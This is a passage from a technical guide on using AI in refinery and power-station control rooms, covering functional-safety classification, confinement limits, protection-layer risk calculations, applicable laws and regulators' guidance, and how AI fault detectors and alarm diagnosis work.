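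*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standards work, criticises the usage levels in TR 5469 because they ignore the actual risk of the whole system and its application. A neural network that trips a pump on a water tank would get the same level as one that trips a column full of propane. A plant can correct for this by grading the consequences first, as the nuclear regulators do, and then using TR 5469 to examine how the AI connects to the safety system.

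TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469, is still in development. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN. Comments on the committee draft of part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project entry, also titled *Artificial intelligence*. A plant choosing a method in October 2026 still has to work from TR 5469, which offers guidance and a classification but no complete set of requirements.

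### Can conventional safeguards make the AI acceptable?

Bye proposes a way to use AI without first proving that it is highly reliable. Testing a confined controller, such as the tank-level controller he describes, shows how it can fail and how often, and a separate safety system limits the consequences. The safety claim can then rest on the conventional equipment, so the AI does not have to be as reliable.

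This approach suits a refinery, where a trip and relief valves may already protect the column from a bad control action. It also avoids requiring more reliability from AI than it can deliver. Bye notes that AI engineers talk about getting correct answers 94% of the time, whereas nuclear process control requires failure rates on the order of one in a million.

However, Bye leaves open which criteria make a system confined, and whether AI will bring unforeseen common cause failures. The answer depends partly on where the limits are enforced. The three nuclear regulators suggest using conventional systems to limit the AI's inputs and outputs, so that trust can be based on the wider design. The 90-tonne limit on the reflux target therefore belongs in the DCS, because a limit inside the AI program could fail with the program, and a language model may not follow a limit stated only in its written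 instructions.

Everything the limits allow must also be safe. Adelard says this includes every combination of outputs, which can be hard to show. Suppose the AI controls both the reflux and the reboiler's heat. A reflux of 90 tonnes an hour is safe while 100 tonnes an hour condense. Reducing the heat until only 80 tonnes condense is also safe if the reflux stays at 70. But if the AI reduces the heat that far with the reflux at 90, the reflux drum loses 10 tonnes an hour, and its five tonnes of liquid run out in half an hour. Engineers can check the combinations of two outputs, but this becomes impractical with twenty.

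The DCS needs to limit how quickly the AI can change a target, as well as the target's value, in every permitted operating mode. An AI could otherwise move the reflux from 50 to 90 and back every few minutes without passing the upper limit, and the swings could upset the column. Adelard warns that learned controllers can be sensitive to noise in their inputs and may oscillate as a result. The DCS should also enforce the ban on using the AI in untested modes such as start-up.

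Tighter limits make the AI safer but may remove the reason for having it. Adelard points out that even a random number generator would be safe if every permitted output were safe. The plant still has to show that the AI works better than a conventional controller within the same limits.

### Links that defeat confinement

A shared sensor is the most familiar hidden link between the AI and the trip. If both read the same transmitter and it sticks, they fail together, even if they run on separate computers and networks.

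An advisory AI with no connection to any valve can still affect a safety function if an operator follows its advice to bypass a trip. Adelard therefore warns against treating an AI as independent of the safety system just because it has no direct interface with it. Engineers should identify who reads the AI's output and what equipment those people can change.

An AI that advises on maintenance can weaken a trip over time, even if its computer has no connection to the control room. Bye notes that work done away from the control room can leave hidden faults that appear only during operation. For example, if an AI recommends testing a shutdown valve every two years instead of every year, a stuck valve could go undiscovered for longer.

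The same model may also run on several units. The three nuclear regulators mention that a common cause failure is possible where AI systems serve several reactor facilities. In a refinery, an update that makes the adviser worse could affect every unit that receives it on the same day. Updating one unit at a time would give engineers a chance to notice the problem before it reaches the other units.

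A proposed system for refuelling ships with hydrogen shows how hard these links can be to judge. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an AI that uses sensor readings to estimate the size of a leak and forecast where the gas will spread. The AI shows operators the forecast and its uncertainty so they can act before the gas reaches a flammable concentration. If the gas does reach that concentration, a separate emergency shutdown controlled by conventional logic closes the valves.

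Flehmig and colleagues place their AI at usage level D because it is not part of the shutdown function. The AI cannot stop the conventional logic from closing the valves, but it uses the same inputs as the shutdown function. If a hydrogen sensor reads too low, operators could see a reassuring forecast while the shutdown fails to act. The AI therefore cannot count as an independent check on the gas sensors.

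Level D is also hard to reconcile with the system's purpose. Flehmig and colleagues want operators to deal with some leaks before they trigger the emergency shutdown. This would change how often the shutdown has to act, which is the example TR 5469 gives for level C. Level C therefore seems the better classification, even if the AI reduces the number of shutdowns. Under level C, the developers would have to show that suitable methods exist for the AI technology itself, and could no longer rely only on its separation from the shutdown.

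### Calculating the effect on accident risk

Process engineers often use layer-of-protection analysis to estimate how often a fault will become an accident. They multiply how often the fault starts by the chance that each protection layer fails:

$$f_{\text{accident}} = f_{\text{fault}} \times PFD_{\text{operator}} \times PFD_{\text{trip}}$$

Here $f$ is a frequency per year and $PFD$ is the probability of failure on demand. Suppose a column has an initiating fault, such as loss of cooling, once every ten years on average, or 0.1 times a year. The operator fails to stop it once in ten demands. The automatic trip has a PFD of 0.01, which is at the less reliable end of safety integrity level (SIL) 2. The calculation gives

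$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

accidents a year, or one every 10,000 years on average.

The plant now adds an AI that sets the reflux and advises the operator. Suppose its bad targets double the rate of initiating faults to 0.2 a year, and its advice misleads the operator when something goes wrong, raising the operator's PFD to 0.5. Both figures are assumptions for this example, not measured effects of AI.

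| Case | Faults a year | Operator PFD | Trip PFD | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| AI doubles the faults | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| AI doubles the faults and misleads the operator | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| AI halves the faults but misleads the operator | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.00025 |

In the third case, the accident rate is ten times higher than without the AI, although nobody has changed the trip. To restore the original rate, the plant would need a trip with a PFD of 0.001, ten times better than the existing one. Preventing the bad targets and the misleading advice would probably be cheaper.

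The last row shows why better control in normal operation is not enough. The AI prevents half of the initiating faults, but the accident rate still rises to two and a half times the original because the operator fails to handle half of the remaining faults (a PFD of 0.5). At that PFD, the AI would have to prevent four out of five faults to leave the accident rate unchanged.

Faults also get past the operator more often, so the trip has to act once every ten years in the third case, compared with about once every 100 years without the AI. A plant can track these demands on the trip, and a rise after the AI is introduced would give warning well before there were enough accidents to count.

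Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose that one in every 100 of the AI-equipped plant's faults comes from a stuck transmitter that also feeds the operator's screen and the trip. Such faults occur 0.002 times a year, and neither the operator nor the trip can stop them. The remaining faults still cause about 0.001 accidents a year, so the total is about 0.003, or thirty times the original rate. The shared transmitter causes 1% of the faults but about two-thirds of the accidents. This calculation leaves out the relief valves, which may prevent an accident but do not make the shared transmitter acceptable.

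### How much credit a control system can have

IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard for the process industries, limits how reliable engineers may assume a control system to be unless it has been designed and managed as a safety system under the standard. The limits apply to the control system both as a source of faults and as protection against them.

As a source of faults, the control system may have an assumed dangerous failure rate no better than 0.00001 an hour. Over a year of continuous operation this is

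$$0.00001 \times 8760 = 0.0876$$

failures, or roughly one every 11 years. The 0.1 faults a year in the example is therefore close to the best rate the plant could assume if the control system were the cause. A supplier might report that its AI controller has run for a year without trouble, but that would not justify using a much lower figure.

A plant may credit an ordinary control system, as a protection layer, with reducing the risk by a factor of 10 at most, or a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1. The system must also be sufficiently independent of whatever started the fault. If the AI caused the bad reflux target, the plant can't credit the same AI with correcting it. Since both limits directly affect the result, engineers should confirm them in the edition of IEC 61511 that applies to their plant.

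The factor of 10 is an upper limit, and installing an AI in the control system is not enough to justify claiming it. The three nuclear regulators state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. Some models give a confidence score with each answer, but Adelard says engineers should not interpret it as a probability or use it in reliability calculations. A model can give a wrong answer a score of 99% because its training data did not include the present conditions.

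A tempting mistake is to count an AI adviser as another protection layer. If its supplier says it finds 90% of faults, the plant might give it a PFD of 0.1 and calculate

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.00001$$

accidents a year, a tenfold improvement. But the adviser can only act through the operator and may share the operator's sensors, so it is not a separate layer. The plant should leave the adviser out of this calculation and consider whether bad advice makes the operator's PFD worse.

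### Should AI be part of a safety function?

One reason to allow AI a safety role is that some hazards have no simple measurement that a conventional trip can use. For example, an AI monitoring camera footage could recognise a gas cloud between two fixed detectors before either responds. If the only existing protection is a person who may not be watching the video, even an imperfect AI could save lives. Adelard accepts that AI might be justified where it prevents greater risks than it creates. The three nuclear regulators give the example of using AI to remove workers from glove boxes, which are sealed enclosures for handling radioactive material. The reduced radiation dose could outweigh a negligible risk of the AI damaging the enclosure.

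The case for keeping AI out is stronger for most trips in a refinery or power station. A trip often depends on a simple condition, such as whether pressure has passed 20.5 barg. A conventional device can check this, and engineers can analyse how the device fails. Adelard argues more broadly that if a conventional program could determine the right answer, the plant should probably use that program. Where no conventional program can do so, it is also hard to build a conventional check on the AI's answer. Restricting the AI to outputs already known to be safe avoids this problem, but often makes it less useful.

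A safety function also needs a reliability target that engineers can justify. A SIL 2 function must have a probability of failure on demand between 0.001 and 0.01, and a neural network's score on a test set does not establish that the network meets this requirement. Even a good score may be weak evidence of how the network will handle the rare faults that the trip exists to stop.

*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) presents three designs from the draft of TR 5469 that could reduce this problem. One has a non-AI backup that takes over when it detects unsafe conditions. For a pressure trip, however, a backup that can reliably detect the danger could do the whole job without the AI. Another design uses a supervisor to restrict the AI to safe actions. For a trip, the supervisor could let the AI request a shutdown but never prevent one.

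Where neither a backup nor safe limits are available, several AI models can vote on what to do. Egawa and Mariani recommend making the models different through measures such as separate teams, training data and sensors. This reduces the chance of a shared mistake but doesn't remove it. If no plant has recorded a certain kind of leak, every model may miss it, and their agreement would then give a false sense of safety.

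The most promising use of AI near a safety function is to let it add a shutdown request while leaving the conventional trip intact. If the AI misses a fault, the trip can still act. This resembles the form of level C in TR 5469 where the AI clearly provides additional risk reduction and its failure is not critical to acceptable risk. Unnecessary shutdowns remain a drawback, and they can be dangerous because the plant has to go through shutdown and start-up again. Managers must also resist weakening the old trip on the grounds that the AI usually acts first.

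Letting an AI replace, delay or block a working conventional trip is much harder to justify. The potential gain is usually fewer unnecessary shutdowns, while a single missed fault could destroy the column. For now, plants should not give AI that role.

### Choosing the AI's authority

The table below gives starting points, based on these judgements, for a refinery or a conventional power station. If a function fits more than one row, the stricter row applies. A nuclear plant may need tighter limits, and Bye concludes that AI should not act on safety systems or in the control loop without human oversight.

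| What the AI does | What can stop a mistake | Authority to give it | Credit in the risk calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches documents away from live operation | An engineer who reads the original document | Allow | None |
| Recommends changes to maintenance | An engineer who checks the effect on fault rates and safeguards | Allow as advice | None; recalculate the fault rate before reducing any work |
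| Detects faults alongside existing alarms | The existing alarms and an operator who checks other instruments | Allow, and keep the existing alarms | None |
| Advises an operator who has time to check | The operator, using independent readings | Allow | None; use a worse operator PFD if the advice could mislead |
| Advises an operator who has only a minute or two | An automatic trip that does not need the operator | Allow only if the trip gives enough protection without the operator | None for the AI or the operator |
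| Sets a target or moves an actuator within fixed limits | Limits in the DCS, the operator and an independent trip | Allow if every permitted combination is safe in every permitted mode | None; count it as a source of faults, at a rate no better than 0.00001 an hour |
| Plans long sequences across several systems | Often only a monitor that reacts after conditions become unsafe | Do not allow where a mistake could cause an accident | None |
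| Requests a shutdown in addition to the existing trip | The existing trip covers a missed fault; nothing may stop an unnecessary shutdown | Consider after studying the risk of unnecessary shutdowns | None |
| Replaces, delays or blocks an existing trip | Perhaps only the relief valves | Do not allow | None |

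## Laws, standards and regulators' guidance that apply

Few rules for refineries and power stations mention AI, but many still apply to it. Process-safety law makes a company responsible for controlling the hazards of its plant, whatever equipment it uses. The company therefore has the same general duties for an AI that sets the reflux in a distillation column as for a valve or a conventional controller.

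A document's importance depends on its legal force. A law binds the plant, and a regulator can order changes, seek penalties or, in serious cases, stop the process. A technical standard binds the plant only if a law, licence or contract requires it, although inspectors may still use it to judge whether the plant's safeguards are good enough. Guidance is advice, so a supplier who claims to "comply" with it may not have met any requirement.

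### Refineries and chemical plants

In the United States, the main law is the process safety management standard, a binding regulation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). It covers most processes that hold at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid, or more than a set amount of certain other hazardous chemicals.

Several of its duties would apply to the AI in the reflux example. The refinery must analyse the hazards of the process, including human factors and what happens if the controls fail, so its analysis must cover a reflux target that is wrong, late or frozen. It must write procedures for each phase of operation, with operating limits and the steps to take when the process leaves them. If the AI may run only in normal operation, the procedures should specify when the operator turns it off. The refinery must also train operators in the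 procedures, inspect and test its controls, and review the AI as a change to the process before using it.

OSHA does not approve a refinery's use of AI in advance. A refinery can put an AI into service without anyone outside the company examining it, and the first outside check may come with an inspection or after an accident.

The regulation also requires equipment to follow "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". IEC 61511 gets much of its force in American refineries from this requirement, because OSHA has accepted the American version of the standard as an example of such practice. A refinery can follow another accepted practice, but it must document that its equipment complies.

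IEC 61511 covers the safety instrumented system, so an AI in the ordinary control system is subject mainly to the standard's rules on independence and risk credit. IEC 61511 offers no method for showing that a learned model inside the safety system is reliable enough. Its parent standard, IEC 61508, helps little. The 2010 edition lists AI only as a technique for correcting faults, and recommends against it at SIL 2 and above. That entry does not cover a neural network that decides when to trip a column.

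In the European Union, the Seveso III Directive sets duties for companies whose sites hold large quantities of dangerous substances, and each member state puts these duties into national law. The companies must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and must be able to prove this to the authorities at any time. Their safety management systems must include procedures for alarm management, which are relevant to any AI that ranks or hides alarms. Sites with the largest quantities must also submit a safety report, which gives the regulator a chance to ask about the AI before an accident.

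Britain has kept similar duties in its Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations 2015. HSE enforces them jointly with the environmental regulators and expects companies to reduce risk as low as is reasonably practicable, which means adding a safeguard unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A fixed limit of 90 tonnes an hour on the AI's reflux target costs very little and could stop the drum from emptying, so a British refinery would struggle to justify leaving it out. Inspectors also use IEC 61511 as a benchmark. The authorities must prohibit operation if a site's safety measures are seriously deficient.

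These general duties don't go out of date whenever AI changes, but they depend on the plant recognising that an AI can affect a hazard. A language-model assistant might be installed as office software and left out of the hazard study, even though operators use it to decide how to respond to an alarm. These laws also give inspectors no AI-specific test to apply, so much depends on whether they know what to ask.

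### Coal and gas power stations

Process-safety law covers conventional power stations less completely than refineries. OSHA's process-safety regulation exempts hydrocarbon fuel that a workplace uses only as fuel, unless the fuel is part of a process with another highly hazardous chemical. A gas-fired station may therefore be exempt, although its owner still has a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. In Europe, a station supplied with gas by pipeline may hold too little fuel to come under the Seveso Directive, while one with large oil tanks may hold enough.

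NFPA 85, the American code for large boilers, calls for separate logic in the system that starts the burners and cuts off their fuel. Where state law or a contract makes the code binding, an AI that optimises combustion cannot share that logic. Many US stations must also follow NERC's mandatory cybersecurity standards, which can apply to an AI server if its failure or misuse could quickly affect the grid. These standards cover protecting the server from attack, but not checking that its advice is correct.

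### Nuclear stations in the United States

An American nuclear station needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose regulations set detailed requirements for equipment. The reactor's protection and control systems must be separate enough that a control failure leaves the protection intact, and only licensed operators may manipulate the reactor's controls. The NRC has also made IEEE 603, an engineering standard for reactor safety systems, legally binding by writing it into its regulations.

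In June 2023, the NRC began to assess whether its rules could accommodate AI. The resulting report, published in October 2024, covered the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable but non-binding ways to meet the regulations. It concluded that the framework was generally sufficient but that more guidance could help in some areas.

The Southwest Research Institute carried out the analysis. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the institute assessed whether a plant could use AI within the scope of each guide, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow this, and whether it gave adequate help in evaluating the AI. The institute found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories.

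| Category | Potential gap |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | The guide assumes that a person will do something an AI could do |
| Special computations | The guide gives too little help in judging a calculation made with AI |
| Pre-operational and initial testing | The recommended tests may leave out the AI or its particular ways of failing |
| Control-room habitability | The guide protects people in the control room, but a fully autonomous plant might need to protect only equipment |
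| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | The guide assumes that people do the routine checks; this category contains the most guides |
| Software for safety-related applications | The guide suits software in general but may need additions for AI |
| Radiation safety support | The guide reserves tasks for certified professionals that an AI adviser might take over |
| Training and human factors | It is unclear whether operators should train on equipment the AI controls, or whether the AI needs a handover switch |

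"Implied manual actions", which are tasks described in guidance written on the assumption that a person would do them, could affect many control-room uses of AI. For example, a guide might describe an operator who checks a pressure reading and starts a pump, though an AI could do both. Nuclear Engineering International reports that most of the regulations require only that an action takes place, without specifying who performs it. The conflict is therefore often with non-binding guides, and a plant can propose another method but must persuade the NRC that it is safe.

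The regulations are stricter about calculations for emergency core cooling and fracture toughness (a material's resistance to cracking), for which they require models based on physics. A neural network trained only on past data would not satisfy this requirement, however accurate it was on a test set.

"Generally sufficient" means that the existing rules leave room for an AI application, not that AI is approved. Reviewers may still lack a way to assess the application. Dennis (2025), an NRC data scientist, acknowledges in the presentation *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* that without guidance both the applicant and the reviewer have difficulty judging whether an application is complete. He adds that AI standards from professional societies do not readily fill the gaps.

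The working group considered nine options. It preferred new guidance, which could range from a desk guide for NRC staff to a single regulatory guide for all uses of AI. The options it found less desirable included leaving everything unchanged, relying on industry bodies' AI standards, and writing new regulations. For now, Dennis recommends that applicants talk to the NRC before they apply and share drafts of their technical reports.

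In November 2026, the NRC still described its framework as generally sufficient, but it had begun to call AI "super intelligence" (SI). The NRC's *Super Intelligence* page says the change follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 and that both terms refer to the same technologies. The new name does not imply that a plant's fault detector has become more capable or that stricter rules apply to it.

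Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for commercial reactors, was a larger change. The NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) took effect on 29 April 2026. Applicants can choose Part 53 instead of the older rules in Parts 50 and 52, which remain in place. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes Part 53 as less prescriptive and more focused on risk and results.

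This gives the designer of a new reactor more freedom to propose AI, but may make the proposal harder to defend. A licence based on risk analysis needs credible failure rates, and no method exists for calculating them for AI components. The designer would probably have to show that the reactor stays safe even if the AI fails.

Existing stations gain little from Part 53 unless they change their licensing route, but the rules that already apply to them may also change. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC is revising its regulations as a whole under an earlier executive order. The 2024 gap assessment predates these changes, so its conclusion may not hold for every revised rule.

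### Nuclear guidance outside the United States

British nuclear stations need a licence whose conditions require a safety case, which is a structured argument that the station is safe enough. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses that argument against broad principles instead of prescribing a design, so an operator can propose using AI but has to justify it.

ONR and the Environment Agency used mock safety cases for two AI applications to test how this might work. According to the IAEA, their report recommended introducing AI gradually, comparing its benefits with those of existing technology and understanding the limits of its training data. The exercise was useful preparation, but it was not an approval of either application for use in a plant.

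The IAEA's 2025 publication is a non-binding technical report, not one of the agency's safety standards. Its recommendations do not represent a consensus of member states. It describes regulatory requirements for AI as still at an early stage.

The IAEA recommends contacting the regulator even if the AI doesn't affect the licensing basis, the requirements and commitments on which the licence depends. Inspectors could still object if the AI led staff to depart from established procedures. The plant should explain whether the model stays fixed or keeps learning, what happens when it stops receiving data, and how engineers will notice if its performance gets worse.

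The IAEA also points out that AI can change how important an existing sensor is to safety. If a temperature sensor once used only for maintenance became an input to an AI that matters for safety, the plant would need to reconsider the sensor's safety classification, even though the sensor itself had not changed.

The report is less clear about what role AI may have in controlling a reactor. It recommends isolating AI from safety-critical systems, and gives reactor control as an example. Elsewhere it discusses AI for reactor control within strict limits, and a backup for an AI used in emergency shutdown. A plant should not treat those examples as permission, since the report does not explain how to show that either use would be safe.

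The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) overview *Nuclear facilities* (2023), also known as TR 63468, describes possible uses of AI such as virtual sensors, anomaly detection, decision support and intelligent control. It also proposes a three-tier structure for future nuclear AI standards. The IEC states that the document sets no requirements, so a nuclear plant cannot use it to show that an AI is acceptable and must still meet the standards that apply to its instrumentation and control systems.

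### The EU AI Act and power stations

The EU's AI Act is the only law here written specifically for AI. Its strictest requirements for control-room products apply to systems it classes as "high-risk". According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can qualify either by having a use listed in Annex III of the act or by being part of a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

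Annex III is the more likely route to high-risk status for AI in a power station. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that, under the draft guidelines, the company using the AI must also be a "critical entity", designated as essential by its government under a separate EU directive. The same product could therefore be high-risk at one power station but not at another.

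The definition of a safety component is narrow. The AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting a dangerous condition or limiting the damage. Systems that only inform people or improve efficiency do not count. McCann FitzGerald's summary includes several examples close to control-room work:

| High-risk in the draft guidelines | Not high-risk in the draft guidelines |
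|---|---|
| Anomaly detection that monitors critical grid functions, such as stability or shutdown procedures | Demand forecasts that help optimise the grid, with separate safety functions |
| A pressure sensor that uses AI in a water system | Predictive maintenance of a gas pipeline, with independent safety systems |
| Surveillance that protects the perimeter of electricity infrastructure | Patrol robots in a heating plant that detect problems but cannot intervene |

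The boundary is hard to apply to a fault detector in a power station. If conventional trips work independently of the detector, it resembles the pipeline tool and may not be high-risk. But it resembles the grid monitor if staff rely on it to detect a dangerous condition. The plant should record which protective role, if any, it gives the AI, because the product's name doesn't determine whether it is high-risk.

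The classification also differs from an engineer's view of risk. An AI that changes a boiler's fuel and air targets to save money may count as optimisation and fall outside the high-risk rules, even though a bad target could start an accident. The same rules may cover a security camera at the fence, which cannot move a valve. A plant that studied only its "high-risk" AI could therefore miss the system most able to upset the process.

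The Commission could still change this boundary. It published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and still describes them as drafts on its Critical Infrastructure page. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. A court might take a broader view, since these systems are listed because their failure could endanger lives, and an optimiser's failure could do that too.

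The supplier of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation, provide for automatic logs and human oversight, and meet requirements for accuracy and cybersecurity. The company running the plant must follow the supplier's instructions and monitor the system in use. A power company that develops its own AI also takes on the supplier's duties.

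In 2026, the EU postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to McCann FitzGerald, a system already in use by the new date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, and public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their existing systems comply. For Annex I systems, Modulos' *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (2026) gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

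A plant that installs an AI in 2027 could avoid the high-risk requirements for years, but a later redesign might make them apply. Asking the supplier for the technical documentation at the start would be safer, because the documentation may be hard to reconstruct after the developers have moved on. McCann FitzGerald notes that a company need not tell its supplier that it is a critical entity, and can instead require high-risk compliance in the purchase documents.

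### Does the AI Act cover oil refineries?

The Annex III list does not include oil, so AI that helps a refinery make petrol or diesel appears to fall outside it. The directive on critical entities does cover oil refining, so a government can designate a refinery as a critical entity, but that does not make the refinery's AI high-risk under Annex III. A refinery that also supplies electricity or heat to a public network should check those activities separately.

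Refinery AI could still count as high-risk through product-safety law. Annex I includes EU laws on pressure equipment and on equipment for explosive atmospheres, both common in refineries. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) sets out two conditions. The AI must be a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law must require a third party to assess the product before sale.

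An AI built into a pressure-limiting device could meet both conditions, because such devices often need an outside assessment. The reflux AI probably would not, because the refinery installs it as control software, not as a safety component of the column. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High Risk AI Systems* supports this reading. The law firm notes that the AI Act does not extend product-safety laws to products they don't already cover.

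Most AI in a refinery's control room will therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules. Seveso still applies, and it is more relevant to a wrong reflux target because it requires the refinery to prevent the resulting accident however the AI is classified.

### CISA's guidance on AI in plant control

The guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published on 3 December 2025 covers all of these plants. It has four principles:

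1. Understand AI, including its risks, its development and the training staff need.
2. Consider whether AI suits the particular plant, and manage its data, suppliers and integration.
3. Establish governance and assurance, with clear responsibilities and thorough testing.
4. Build in oversight and safe ways to fail.

The guidance is voluntary and does not override any existing legal duty. It could still influence what regulators and courts expect, because nine agencies from seven countries, including the United States, support it, and companies including BP contributed to it.

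The agencies advise plants to limit AI's active control of physical equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the AI's response. They warn that problems can grow before operators notice them. The advice still allows closed-loop AI. A plant could, for example, let an AI adjust reflux within fixed limits, provided the plant had a good reason and a reliable way to return to conventional control.

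The guidance is firmer about language models, which "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, because AI can hallucinate and may be too unreliable for critical decisions. This clearly rules out letting a language model decide whether to trip a column. Whether it also rules out a model that tells an operator to keep the column running is less clear, but a cautious plant would follow the advice there too if the operator had no time to check.

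CISA and its partners also recommend asking whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI. They note that international AI standards mostly suit office IT, so certification to one of them may be weak evidence of how an AI behaves in a control room.

A plant can make some of this advice binding through its purchase contract. The agencies suggest requiring suppliers to disclose what AI their products contain and where the models run, and to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice. The contract should also let the operator disable AI features. These terms matter most when a routine control-system upgrade includes AI, because the plant might not otherwise know it was there.

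### Rules by type of plant

| Plant | Rule | Force | What it demands of an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| US refinery or chemical plant | OSHA process safety management | Law | Include the AI in hazard analysis, procedures, training and equipment checks |
| EU refinery or chemical plant | Seveso III, through national law | Law | Show that the site has taken all necessary measures to prevent a major accident, including one the AI could cause |
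| UK refinery or chemical plant | COMAH Regulations 2015 | Law | Reduce the AI's risks as low as is reasonably practicable |
| Refinery or chemical plant | IEC 61511 | Standard; regulators use it as a benchmark | Keep the safety system independent of the AI and limit the credit for ordinary controls |
| US coal or gas station | General duty to workers; NERC cybersecurity standards where they apply | Law; mandatory standards | Control recognised hazards and protect AI systems that could affect the grid |
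| US boiler plant | NFPA 85 | Standard; binding where law or contract requires it | Keep the AI out of the burner safety logic |
| EU power station designated as a critical entity | AI Act, Annex III | Law; high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | Meet the high-risk requirements if the AI is a safety component |
| EU refinery or power station | AI Act, Annex I | Law; high-risk duties from 2 August 2028 | Meet the high-risk requirements if the AI is a safety component of a regulated product that needs third-party assessment |
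| Existing US nuclear station | NRC licence and regulations | Law | Stay within the licence and keep reactor protection separate from control |
| New US nuclear station | NRC Part 53 | Law, if the applicant chooses this route | Show that the reactor meets its safety requirements with the AI in use |
| UK nuclear station | ONR licence conditions | Law | Justify the AI in the safety case |
| Any nuclear station | IAEA NR-T-1.26 | Guidance | Assess the risks, isolate AI from safety-critical systems and contact the regulator early |
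| Any nuclear station | IEC TR 63468 | Information only | Nothing |
| Any plant | CISA and partners' four principles | Voluntary guidance | Limit active control without a person, keep language models out of safety decisions and provide a fallback |

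## Using AI to detect faults and guide alarm response

Most of the AI now entering control rooms only detects faults or advises the operator. Such a tool can still do harm if it misses a fault, attributes it to the wrong equipment or sends so many false alerts that operators stop reading them. Plant staff therefore need to know how often the tool is right under their plant's conditions, and a supplier's accuracy figure may be a poor guide to that.

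### How a fault detector works

To build a detector for a distillation column, engineers start with sensor records from periods when the column ran well. The records should cover summer and winter, high and low feed rates and the usual range of feeds, because the detector will treat anything absent from them as abnormal. They should also exclude faults, which the model would otherwise learn as normal. Faults are difficult to exclude because old records seldom have labels. *Steam Turbine Anomaly Detection* (2024) describes a detector for thermal power stations that must handle abnormal readings hidden in its training data.

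The engineers then train a model to predict each sensor's reading from the others. The residual is the difference between a reading and its prediction. If the model predicts a column pressure of 16.8 barg and the transmitter reads 18.0 barg, the residual is 1.2 bar.

To watch many sensors at once, the detector can combine their residuals into one number:

$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{x_i-\hat{x}_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

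Here $x_i$ is the reading of sensor $i$, $\hat{x}_i$ is the model's estimate, and $\sigma_i$ is the sensor's normal spread, which puts bars and degrees on the same scale. $Q$ rises when the readings become inconsistent with each other. It may stay low if the whole column moves to an unusual state in which the readings are still consistent, so many detectors also calculate Hotelling's $T^2$, which measures how far the column is from its usual operating point.

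Next, the engineers set a threshold for each number. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulated a reactor that feeds a distillation column, and set each threshold at the 99th percentile, a level that only 1% of normal results should exceed. The detector confirmed a fault after three results in a row above the threshold. It confirmed a failed reflux pump within 2 minutes, a loss of condenser cooling within 1.5 minutes and a biased pressure sensor within 1 minute. A vent valve that was slowly losing capacity took 8.5 minutes, because the pressure had to move far enough from normal to be detected.

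The last step is to decide who should receive each alert. ISA-18.2, the American standard for alarm management, reserves the word "alarm" for a condition that needs a timely response from the operator. A loss of cooling qualifies, but a warning that a pump bearing may wear out next month does not and should go to a maintenance engineer.

### Telling a faulty sensor from a faulty process

A large residual shows that something has changed, but the cause may be the process or the sensor. In the plant that Vyas and Mercangöz simulated, hydrogen leaves the reactor through a valve that controls the pressure. If the vent becomes partly blocked, less hydrogen escapes and the pressure rises. If the pressure sensor starts to read low, the controller closes the valve to bring the reading back up, so again less hydrogen escapes and the pressure rises. The two faults need different responses, and an operator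 can separate them by comparing several signals:

| Signal | Blocked vent | Pressure sensor that reads low |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen flow | Falls at first | Falls at first |
| True pressure | Rises | Rises |
| Pressure on the screen | Rises | Drops, then returns to its target |
| Command to the valve | Open further | Close |
| Separate pressure gauge | Agrees with the screen | Shows more than the screen |

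Automatic diagnosis can confuse faults that have similar early symptoms. Vyas and Mercangöz compared three methods on 20 scenarios with one or more faults. A set of fixed rules ranked a true fault first in 14 scenarios, and two language models did so in 15 and 18. Most errors involved either faults with similar early symptoms or upstream disturbances that resembled a condenser problem. All three methods had a true fault among their top three choices every time. A display that listed three possible causes, with a check to tell them apart, would therefore have been more useful than one that named a single cause.

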